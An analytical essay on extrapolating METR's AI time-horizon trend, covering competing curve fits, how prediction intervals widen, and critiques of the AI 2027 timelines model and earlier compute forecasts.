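Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used one Bayesian model to fit both METR's individual task results and the trend over time. He modelled the growth of ability as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating S-curve. All four fitted about equally well, with the same Brier score.

The next table shows when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, a threshold from forecasts of automated coding. The date has a 95% probability of falling within the 95% credible interval, if the model's assumptions are right.

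| Curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Choosing among the three growing curves changes the forecast date for the one-month threshold by only ten months, while the S-curve hardly ever reaches that threshold. For the 125-year threshold, the gap between the growing curves widens to two and a half years.

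Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from his prior, the assumption he made before seeing the data, so METR's results contained almost no information about the date.

His near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main comparison scores predictions of single results left out of the fit. The model can estimate each AI system's ability from that system's many other results, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out all the later systems, as Epoch did, is a harder test.

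The two analyses also cover different periods. Moss's main analysis uses only the newer Time Horizon 1.1 data, which he says begin roughly where the trend bends. A straight line fitted to the period after a break is compatible with Epoch's finding of one.

In a reply, Kwa guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period since 2019. Moss then added the older models and again found little difference in fit, although a single smooth curve did not follow the bend well.

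He acknowledges that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. He also let AI coding tools choose the priors and didn't test how much the priors affected the results. That is a real gap because the data provide so little information about the curve's long-run shape.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claims in the title that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The claim depends on how an 80% horizon is defined when some tasks of the same length are much harder than others. Suppose a third of one-hour tasks are easy for a model, a third average and a third hard, and it solves 97%, 80% and 33% of them. Its success rate is 80% on a one-hour task of average difficulty but only 70% on a random one, so one hour is its 80% horizon under the first definition but not the second. If the model solved half of the average tasks, the easy and hard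 ones would balance out, so the 50% horizon is the same under both definitions.

Moss calls the two versions typical and marginal. For Claude Opus 4.5, his model gives a typical 80% horizon of around 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes. METR's figure is 42 minutes.

Moss argued that the marginal version is what matters in practice, and that METR was reporting something close to the typical version. Kwa disagreed with the second point because METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so the hard ones already lower its estimate. Moss conceded that he had described METR's method wrongly.

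Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, had built his own Bayesian version. He agreed that the marginal definition is correct and used it, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were about one-eighth as long.

Barry thought the treatment of human times might explain the difference. Moss estimated one spread of difficulty for all tasks, so an error in METR's estimate of a task's human time makes that task look unusually hard or easy for AI. Barry handled timed and estimated tasks separately and used only the timed ones to calculate the horizon. Moss agreed that this could explain his shorter horizons. METR also suggested in its March note that correcting for errors in human times would raise 80% horizons, perhaps by 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

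The claim of a tenfold error is therefore not well supported. Even if it were right, it would affect the forecast dates less, because the slope would stay the same. In Moss's own results, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months with the straight line and by 11 months with the quadratic.

### What caused the break in 2024

Knowing why the trend changed might help settle the shape if curve-fitting can't. Reasoning models are the leading explanation, but at first glance the change seems to have come too early for them to be the cause. One analyst repeatedly removed a fifth of METR's record-setting models and refitted a line with a break to the rest. In half of the refits, the break fell between late February and early May 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out in September. Korenblit, a data science student who extended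 Moss's analysis, also found a break in early 2024. His method gave the broken line 64% of the weight when combining its predictions with those of a straight line, which he called "a lean, not a clear win".

The fitted break could come before September 2024 even if reasoning models caused the acceleration, because the fitted line can change slope but can't jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump that month, the line would have to start climbing earlier to reach it. Epoch's two index lines suggest this effect can be as large as seven months, since the reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, that long before the first reasoning model.

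The fast progress of non-reasoning models during 2024 is a more serious difficulty. Part of the cause may have been something introduced before reasoning models that then helped both groups. Epoch AI notes that several changes happened within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. "Reasoning" may therefore be a convenient label for all of them.

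The break may also come from the tests. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, the source of the earlier objection to capability scales, extends that objection to time horizons. METR's suite combines very short SWAA tasks with longer HCAST tasks, and progress on the suite speeds up around when models run out of SWAA tasks to improve on.

A long task may amount to a series of short steps that must all succeed. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task 54% of the time. A small, steady improvement could therefore look like a sudden speed-up once longer tasks determine the score. If the reasoning-heavy benchmarks added to the capabilities index in 2024 distorted it in the same way, the index's break and METR's wouldn't confirm each other.

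The WeirdML results fit both explanations. They show no break, as we would expect if reasoning training didn't help with the benchmark's unusual format. The measurement explanation also predicts no break, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with no change from easier to harder tests. A more useful test would run the same models on old and new tasks, with reasoning switched on and off. If reasoning caused the break, the gap between the two settings should appear on both sets of tasks, and models with reasoning switched off should stay near the old trend.

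A causal explanation adds evidence for a curve when it predicts something the analyst didn't use to choose that curve. It adds very little if the analyst saw a bend in the chart and then searched for an event near that date.

Knowing what caused a trend may not be enough to forecast it. Epoch, which fits separate lines, and Ge and colleagues, who use a two-part model, both attribute the recent gains to reasoning. Extending Epoch's line assumes the gains will continue at 14 points a year, while Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a technology with its own ceiling. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know what limits the gains from reasoning, such as the supply of computing power or training tasks.

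Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point with epidemics, which people can forecast from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For a process that nobody understands, the essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last, on average, about as long as it already has. The essay counts from 2019, which gives the AI trend an expected seven more years and a 22% chance of changing within two. But the rule counts from the trend's last change in shape. If that was in 2024, the trend was about two years old when the essay came out, and the same formula gives a 50% chance of another change within two years.

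## How error grows beyond the data

Even if a straight line on a logarithmic axis is the right curve, a forecast made from it has a margin of error that grows with distance. At a future date t*, the prediction interval runs above and below the line by

multiplier × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Σ(t_i − t̄)²)

Here t_i are the release dates of the n models in the fit, and t̄ is their average.

- s is the typical vertical gap between the models and the line. To get it, square the gaps, add them up, divide by n − 2 and take the square root.
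- The 1 stands for the scatter of the new model itself.
- 1/n stands for the uncertainty in the line's average height, which shrinks as models are added.
- The last term stands for the uncertainty in the slope.
- The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval it is 2.78 with six models, and it falls towards 1.96 with many.

The last term makes the interval grow. A least-squares line always passes through the point given by the average date and average value, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point. The resulting error doubles when the distance from the average date doubles. The term is divided by Σ(t_i − t̄)² because widely spread dates determine the slope more precisely than clustered ones.

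### The six models at the end of 2027

The fit to six METR models gave a doubling time of 153 days (152.5 before rounding). Extending it to 31 December 2027 takes five steps:

1. Find s. The gaps between the models and the line are 0.11, −0.47, 0.21, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.16 doublings. Their squares add up to 0.466. Dividing by 4 and taking the root gives 0.341.
2. Extend the line. The target is day 1,753, which is 1,063 days after the average day, 690. The height is 6.23 + 1,063/152.5 = 13.20 doublings above one minute, or 156 hours.
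3. Add up the terms under the root: 1 + 0.17 + 1,063²/616,790 = 3.00. The root is 1.73.
4. Multiply: 2.78 × 0.341 × 1.73 = 1.64 doublings, which is a factor of 3.1.
5. Divide and multiply 156 hours by 3.1. The interval runs from about 50 to 490 hours.

Converting the ends of the interval from doublings to hours is valid because an interval calculated on logarithms keeps its stated probability when converted back, as Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals*. The central figure becomes a median, so the result is equally likely to fall above or below it.

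The same steps for other dates show how the interval widens.

| Date | Days after the average date | Central projection | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 296 | 4.8 hours | factor of 2.1 |
| 31 December 2026 | 698 | 30 hours | factor of 2.5 |
| 31 December 2027 | 1,063 | 156 hours | factor of 3.1 |
| 31 December 2030 | 2,159 | 22,800 hours | factor of 7.0 |

The slope accounts for 1.83 of the 3.00 under the square root by the end of 2027, and for almost all of the total by 2030.

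### The choice of rate matters more

A forecast for the end of 2027 can start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, 767 days earlier, and apply the fastest and slowest of METR's three doubling times. Unrounded, these are 88.6 days for the trend since 2024 and 196.5 days for the trend since 2019.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 767 days | Horizon on 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 3.90 | 80 hours |
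| 88.6 days | 8.66 | 2,150 hours |

The 2,150-hour result is 27 times the 80-hour one, whereas the top of the six-model interval is about ten times the bottom. The 80-hour result falls inside that interval, but the 2,150-hour result is more than four times its upper limit.

The interval excludes the faster rate because the formula assumes that one constant rate has applied since GPT-4. Without GPT-4, the five remaining models lie slightly closer to the line fitted to them (s falls from 0.34 to 0.31), but the interval becomes much wider because their dates are so close together. The central projection rises to about 530 hours, with a 95% interval from 25 to 11,000 hours, which includes both 80 and 2,150.

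Most of the six-model forecast's apparent precision comes from one old model and the assumption that it belongs on the same line as the others. A formal interval can omit a forecast's largest uncertainty because the formula assumes the chosen line is correct. Similarly, scaling laws that fit the data almost equally well can diverge widely beyond it.

The capability index in the Rosetta Stone paper has the same problem. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028, but called this extrapolation naive and warned that the trend might already have changed. The 95% interval for their overall rate doesn't include the faster rate they estimated for the period after April 2024.

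### What else the interval leaves out

Penn State's statistics course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response* lists the conditions for using the formula. The new date must be within the range the model covers, the relationship must be linear, and the errors must be independent, be normally distributed and have equal variance. Any forecast of the future violates the first condition, and METR's data probably violate several of the others.

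Some errors affect all the points together and so don't show up as scatter. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Suppose the recorded times are right at GPT-4's horizon and twice the true times at Opus 4.5's, and the error keeps growing at the same rate beyond that. One of the 6.5 doublings between the two models would then not be real. The true doubling time would be 180 days, and the projection for the end of 2027 would drop from 156 hours to 47, just below the interval. The corrected points would fit their line exactly as well as the published ones fit theirs, so readers couldn't detect the problem from the chart.

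METR argues in its limitations note that such errors wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. That is reasonable for the trend since 2019, where a twofold error spread over 13 doublings changes the rate by only 8%. But a shorter period contains fewer real doublings, so the same error changes the rate more.

The formula also requires the models to be independent, but all six come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company's successive models often share data and training methods. If the six provided only as much information about the scatter as four independent models, the multiplier would rise from 2.78 to 4.30. This alone would widen the 2027 interval from a factor of 3.1 to 5.8.

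Even models from different companies can make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging all three models is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. This figure can't be used directly in the formula for METR's chart, because it measures errors on individual questions rather than deviations from a trend over time. But it shows that counting models can greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence.

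Growth can also change because its causes change, for example if companies run short of computing power or find a better training method. Chatfield gives such changes as one reason why, in forecasting generally, outcomes fall outside 95% intervals more than 5% of the time. Another is that analysts search for the best-fitting model and then calculate the interval as if they had known from the start that the model was right.

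His most striking example is a study by Draper of ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. None of the ten prediction intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, which is normally the only part analysts count. If the same share applied to the six-model fit, the interval for 2027 would widen to a factor of about 13 either way, or 12 to 2,000 hours. There is no particular reason to expect the same share for AI, but the example illustrates how much uncertainty a formula can miss.

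Finally, the formula doesn't account for the shortage of long tasks. The central projection for 2027 is five times the suite's 30-hour limit, and errors grow near the top of the range. The 95% interval for GPT-4's horizon spans a factor of about four, compared with a factor of eight for the standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In METR's March 2026 note, noise in the human times barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The bias therefore mainly affects the newest models, where it can change the slope of the trend line.

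### A random walk instead of a fixed line

A fixed trend line treats each deviation as temporary. If one model is far above the line, the forecaster still expects the next to be back on it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that deviations last. They studied the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. With y as the logarithm of cost and μ as its average yearly change, the two assumptions are:

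- Fixed line: y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t
- Random walk with drift: y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Both e_t and n_t are random shocks. On the fixed line, a shock affects only one year. In the random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. Even a forecaster who knew μ exactly would make larger errors further ahead in the random walk, whereas the error around a fixed line with known values wouldn't grow.

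To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value and add τ times the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and the second from the error in estimating μ. The second overtakes the first when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. (K also has to be estimated. Measured against that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.)

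The next table applies both formulas to six yearly values, so m is 5. Each column gives the typical error as a multiple of the error one year ahead.

| Years ahead | Fixed line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date as if later data were unknown. Using six years of data each time, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in one year tended to carry over into the next, and the predicted errors matched the actual ones well once the researchers assumed that 63% of each shock carried over.

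With that correction, the method gives a full range of possible outcomes. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, but the method still gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

This margin of error is more trustworthy than one from the straight-line formula, because Farmer and Lafond checked it against real forecasts, including some where the trend changed suddenly. But their choice of technologies probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

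A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between two such methods is weak evidence that either is right.

### The AI data it would need

Applying the random walk directly to METR's six models, with shocks scaled to the uneven gaps between releases, gives an interval for the end of 2027 that extends by a factor of about 170 either way. That is far too wide to be useful. Most of the width comes from two short gaps. The measured horizon doubled in the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, then fell slightly in the 36 days before Claude Opus 4. The method treats both changes as real and permanent, although measurement error could explain much of them.

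To apply the method properly, a forecaster would need frontier scores at regular intervals on a consistent scale. METR measures some models late and skips others, and its three oldest horizons come from the earlier task suite. Repeatedly measuring the same models on new sets of tasks would help separate test error from changes in the technology. The series would also have to be longer. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window to 16 yearly changes, and METR's chart covers only about six.

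Most of all, the forecaster would need many AI series with separate histories, because one short series can't show how large forecast errors usually are. Time horizons in other domains would help only a little, since they mostly measure the same models.

Using other technologies to estimate the size of the shocks is also risky. In Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies, faster progress came with larger shocks. Extending that relationship to METR's long-run growth rate would make a typical yearly shock a factor of 2.7. But METR's horizons have grown faster than any of those technologies improved, so this estimate depends on the relationship holding outside the range of the data.

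## Turning a trend into a date

A horizon of 156 hours at the end of 2027 is only a point on a chart. To forecast an event from it, such as AI taking over a company's programming, a forecaster needs a threshold on the chart and an argument that crossing it will bring the event about. The threshold enters the arithmetic directly. At a constant doubling time,

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

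so doubling the required horizon delays the event by one doubling time. The argument doesn't appear in the formula at all, which makes it easy to skip.

### What a long horizon would mean

A 50% horizon of one month doesn't mean that people could hand month-long projects to AI. METR says in its limitations note that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Nobody can tell from METR's chart when AI will reach that level of reliability, because measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in every band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

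Doubling an AI's time horizon also does not mean that it automates twice as much work. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, METR would need detailed records of how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

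Even the meaning of a very long time horizon is unclear. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a person, so its measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### A forecast of 17 weeks

Index scores need an extra conversion, because nobody knows what a score of 4.5 would let an AI do. Ho and colleagues therefore translated their scores into time horizons. They took the models that also had a METR horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. (Of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median explained 62%.) The result was

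horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula must give the horizon in minutes, because its values of 3.8 for GPT-4, 108 for o3 and 181 for GPT-5 roughly match METR's original measurements of 5.4, 110 and 138 minutes. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year and doubles about every four months.

Ho and colleagues projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They don't specify in the main text whether a week means 168 hours or a 40-hour work week. The next table applies the published formula to several scores. The formula's coefficients are rounded, so the last digits of the results are unreliable.

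| Score in October 2028 | Horizon (hours) | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 4.3 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 4.4 | 1,920 | 11 | 48 |
| 4.5 | 2,780 | 17 | 70 |
| 4.66 | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

The published numbers match 168-hour weeks. Three more years of growth from GPT-5's score of 2.65 would also explain both ends of the interval. At the lowest and highest plausible rates (0.45 and 0.67 units a year), the score would reach 4.0 and 4.66, or 2.6 and 30 weeks.

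The central figure of 17 weeks doesn't fit that pattern. Three years at 0.55 units a year would bring the score to 4.3, or eight weeks. The paper's text gives a score of around 4.4, and a chart caption gives a rise of 1.8 units, which would bring the score to 4.45. The 17 weeks therefore seem to come from a different calculation than the interval around them.

The definition of a week matters when comparing forecasts. A calendar week has 168 hours and METR's working month has 167, so 17 calendar weeks equal about 17 months of work by METR's convention. A reader who assumed ordinary 40-hour working weeks would think of a four-month project. This 4.2-fold difference equals eight or nine months of progress at this pace.

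The interval also seems to leave out error in the conversion. The forecast depends on the line staying accurate up to a score of about 4.5, far above the score of any model in the paper. If the true slope were 10% lower and the line still passed through the same point at a score of 2, the 17 weeks would shrink to less than seven.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known attempt to predict the date of an event from METR's chart is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). It accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human research engineer on 5% of its computing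 power.

The simpler of their two methods extends the time horizon:

1. Start at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Let the first doubling take 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster recent one.
3. Choose a shape. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more.
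4. Stop at the required horizon, which is ten years for Lifland and a month and a half for Jurkovic.
5. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than the public ones METR tests.
6. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

A program repeats this thousands of times, drawing most of the values from wide ranges. Lifland's range for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years.

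His central value shows how much a threshold can depend on judgement. He thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects that take the best people six months. To allow for the differences between such projects and METR's tasks, he set the threshold on METR's scale at ten years. This 20-fold adjustment adds 19 months to the forecast at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

These calculations use the central values and measure all durations in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Lifland's threshold of ten years is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half takes ten doublings. If we count from March 2025 and leave out steps 5 and 6, a constant doubling time gives December 2028 for Jurkovic's threshold and April 2031 for Lifland's. If the doubling time shrinks (superexponential growth), the dates are August 2027 and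 April 2028, only eight months apart even though the thresholds differ by a factor of 80.

### Infinity after 45 months

With a first doubling time T and each later doubling taking d times as long as the last, n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total never exceeds T / (1 − d). With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028.

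In June 2025 a computational physicist critiquing the forecast worked through the code and pointed out that neither the starting horizon nor the threshold appears in that limit. Another reader had changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still put the most likely arrival in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The most likely date stayed early because the 36 doublings added by the lower start delay Lifland's threshold by only eight months in the hand calculation with the central values.

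*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in late 2025, argues that the doubling time depends on the level of capability, not the date. On this view, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, so that the horizon is growing at the same rate as before when it reaches 15 minutes. Under that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and more than 160 years to become a superhuman coder.

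This answers the nanosecond example well, but anyone who updates the forecast must then shorten the first doubling time as real horizons rise. A forecaster who enters each new horizon but keeps T at 4.5 months will always predict an infinite horizon 45 months after the latest update.

It also doesn't establish that growth is superexponential. The forecasters give two arguments that it is. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Second, short tasks depend more on scattered specialist knowledge, while long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills are similar from one project to the next, so an AI that learned them for a one-year task could apply most of them to a two-year task.

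In reply to an earlier version of this case, the critic gave the example that, on the central superexponential path, the horizon eventually goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Little new computing power or data would arrive in that time, and the model counts the effect of AI on research separately, so it is unclear what would cause the jump.

The argument from infinity is reasonable about the distant end of the curve, and METR calls it a good argument in its note. But it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend or how sharply, and the forecast depends on both. The critic fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's early data, and they fit almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

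### What the critic found in the code

The critic also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had slowed AI research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its unaided speed, which made no sense.

The cause was a bug in step 6. Under Lifland's settings, AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these speeds, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later.

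The forecasters admit that they would have found the mistake if they had run the model backwards before publication. After the fix, the superexponential version fitted METR's past data much better, but the constant-doubling version fitted the oldest AI models worse. The forecasters attribute the superexponential version's better fit largely to luck.

The write-up had two other problems. The second method, which Lifland preferred, begins with the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench. The write-up described finding that date by fitting an S-curve to past scores, but the program used a range that each forecaster had chosen. The forecasters replied that the write-up listed these ranges, but agreed that it should have been clearer.

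A chart on the *AI 2027* website also showed a curve that didn't come from the model. It was a simplified version in which each doubling of the horizon was supposed to take 15% less time than the last. The forecasters later found a bug there too. Their code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, so anyone trying to reproduce the curve from its caption would have got a different one.

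Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. A better treatment of diminishing returns in research added 13 months to the time-horizon method's median, and letting superexponential growth begin later in some runs added five months. All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

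The forecasters call this sort of revision normal and say their main conclusion, that 2027 was a serious possibility, still holds. A 30% chance is still serious, but the forecast shifted by more than two years with no new measurements of AI. That shift is a better guide to the model's reliability than any of its published intervals.

### The later model and its most sensitive value

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts when an "Automated Coder", which could replace an AI project's entire coding staff, will arrive. The model extends METR's trend along effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of calendar time, so a shortage of chips or investment delays the forecast date, and AI that speeds up research brings it forward.

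The new model puts the older milestone, the superhuman coder, in 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the first version. Most of the difference comes from how the new model represents AI's contribution to research. The forecasters say such modelling changes moved their views on full coding automation more than all the new evidence since April did.

Linking the trend to the event still takes judgement. The project describes its required horizon as a guess, and most of Lifland's further adjustments are judgements too. With his settings, the model's median for full coding automation is late 2030. He moves this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gives a 10% chance that it comes by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2085.

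The later model keeps the value d, now called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", with a central estimate of 0.92. Lifland checked it by first estimating how hard various doublings would be and then looking at what his estimates implied. They suggested that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. The forecasters kept the formula because they found no better one that was equally simple.

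METR warns that changing this one value can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing it. One reader set the value to 1, which makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute, and got 2042.

The next table uses a simpler calculation to show how the value interacts with the threshold. It starts from the April 2025 values (15 minutes and 4.5 months) and leaves out all effects of AI on research, so the dates illustrate sensitivity and are not forecasts.

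| d | One year of work | Three years | Ten years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | May 2034 | June 2036 | March 2039 | never |
| 1 | January 2030 | August 2030 | April 2031 | never |
| 0.95 | November 2028 | February 2029 | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 0.92 | April 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.9 | January 2028 | February 2028 | April 2028 | December 2028 |

Lowering the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by seven months if doubling time is constant (d = 1), by less than two months if d is 0.9, and by more than two years if d is 1.1. With the requirement kept at three years, lowering d from 1 to 0.9 brings the date forward by 30 months.

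The threshold can look unimportant in a sensitivity test just because the tester assumed superexponential growth. A fair test has to vary the threshold and the growth assumption together.

The full model's dates are more spread out than the table's, partly because investment and computing power grow more slowly in the model's later years. If the horizon hasn't reached the threshold by then, each remaining doubling takes longer.

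### Where the human and AI curves cross

Another proposal avoids guessing how many years of work count as human level. The people METR timed, like the AIs, failed more often on longer tasks, so one analyst fitted a success curve to them too. An AI's horizon is then the task length at which its curve crosses the human one. The AI succeeds more often than people on tasks shorter than this and less often on longer ones. It reaches human level when its success rate falls no faster with task length than theirs, because its horizon is then infinite.

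Suppose an AI leads people by 2 logits on one-minute tasks, but its success falls by slightly more than theirs each time task length doubles. Suppose also that this extra loss per doubling shrinks by 0.1 logits a year.

| Extra loss per doubling (logits) | Crossing point | Time until the AI reaches human level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 0.10 | 8.7 working years | 1 year |
| 0.05 | 9 million working years | 6 months |

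The horizon changes by a factor of a million between the last two rows, but the date changes by only six months. The horizon changes so much because calculating it involves dividing by a number close to zero. The date depends only on when that number reaches zero.

The real data show the same pattern. The analyst put Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million working years. METR's human testers may not have had strong incentives, so the analyst also tested the assumption that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The horizon fell to 35.9 minutes, but the projected date of human level moved only from early to late 2026.

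In the AI 2027 model, the present horizon is a fixed input and the date is highly sensitive to d. Here the date is fairly stable, at least under this one change, even though the present horizon is almost meaningless. Forecasters can't tell which of these cases applies to a forecast without rerunning it.

A stable date can still be wrong. One commenter objected that the slopes of successive models' curves vary without a consistent trend. The analyst agreed that the slopes are noisy and that the trend across all companies became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5. The commenter also suspected that Opus 4.5's curve was shallow because the model failed surprisingly on easy tasks, an effect Barry later demonstrated for Opus 4.6.

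The larger difficulty is defining the event being forecast. The analyst thinks Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with METR's human testers, but doesn't claim that it was as good as a properly motivated software engineer. On that reading, an AI had already reached the "human level" threshold in November 2025, when companies still needed their programmers.

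## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Several published forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. The comparison is fair only if the forecaster fixed each forecast at a known date and the measure has stayed the same since. It must also include every forecast, because people tend to remember the spectacular hits and misses.

Complete counts of how forecasts turned out are rare. One comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Its authors publicly grade them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. These rates are hard to interpret because the forecasters grade themselves, and because 48% is poor for safe predictions but very good for bold ones.

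*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from an essay that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on-track predictions can still fail, so they are weaker evidence than predictions that have already come true.

### OpenAI's compute trend

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. OpenAI didn't predict a date for anything, but it did argue that people should prepare for far more capable systems as long as the trend continued. (Two months later, Carey (2018) quoted the doubling time as 3.5 months, so OpenAI seems to have revised the page. Over six years, that small difference changes the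 projection by a factor of 1.5.)

Training compute didn't keep growing as fast as OpenAI's trend, which was fitted to only 15 systems. Researchers who went on to found Epoch AI collected a larger dataset and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. That is growth of 4.3 times a year, compared with nearly 12 times a year at OpenAI's rate.

OpenAI's chart begins with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that took about 5×10^17 FLOP to train. At the old rate of doubling every 3.4 months, training compute would have reached 7×10^28 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to the estimate from the *AI 2027* scenario that *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) quotes. The projection is about 3,500 times too high, and the actual doubling time between the two systems was five months.

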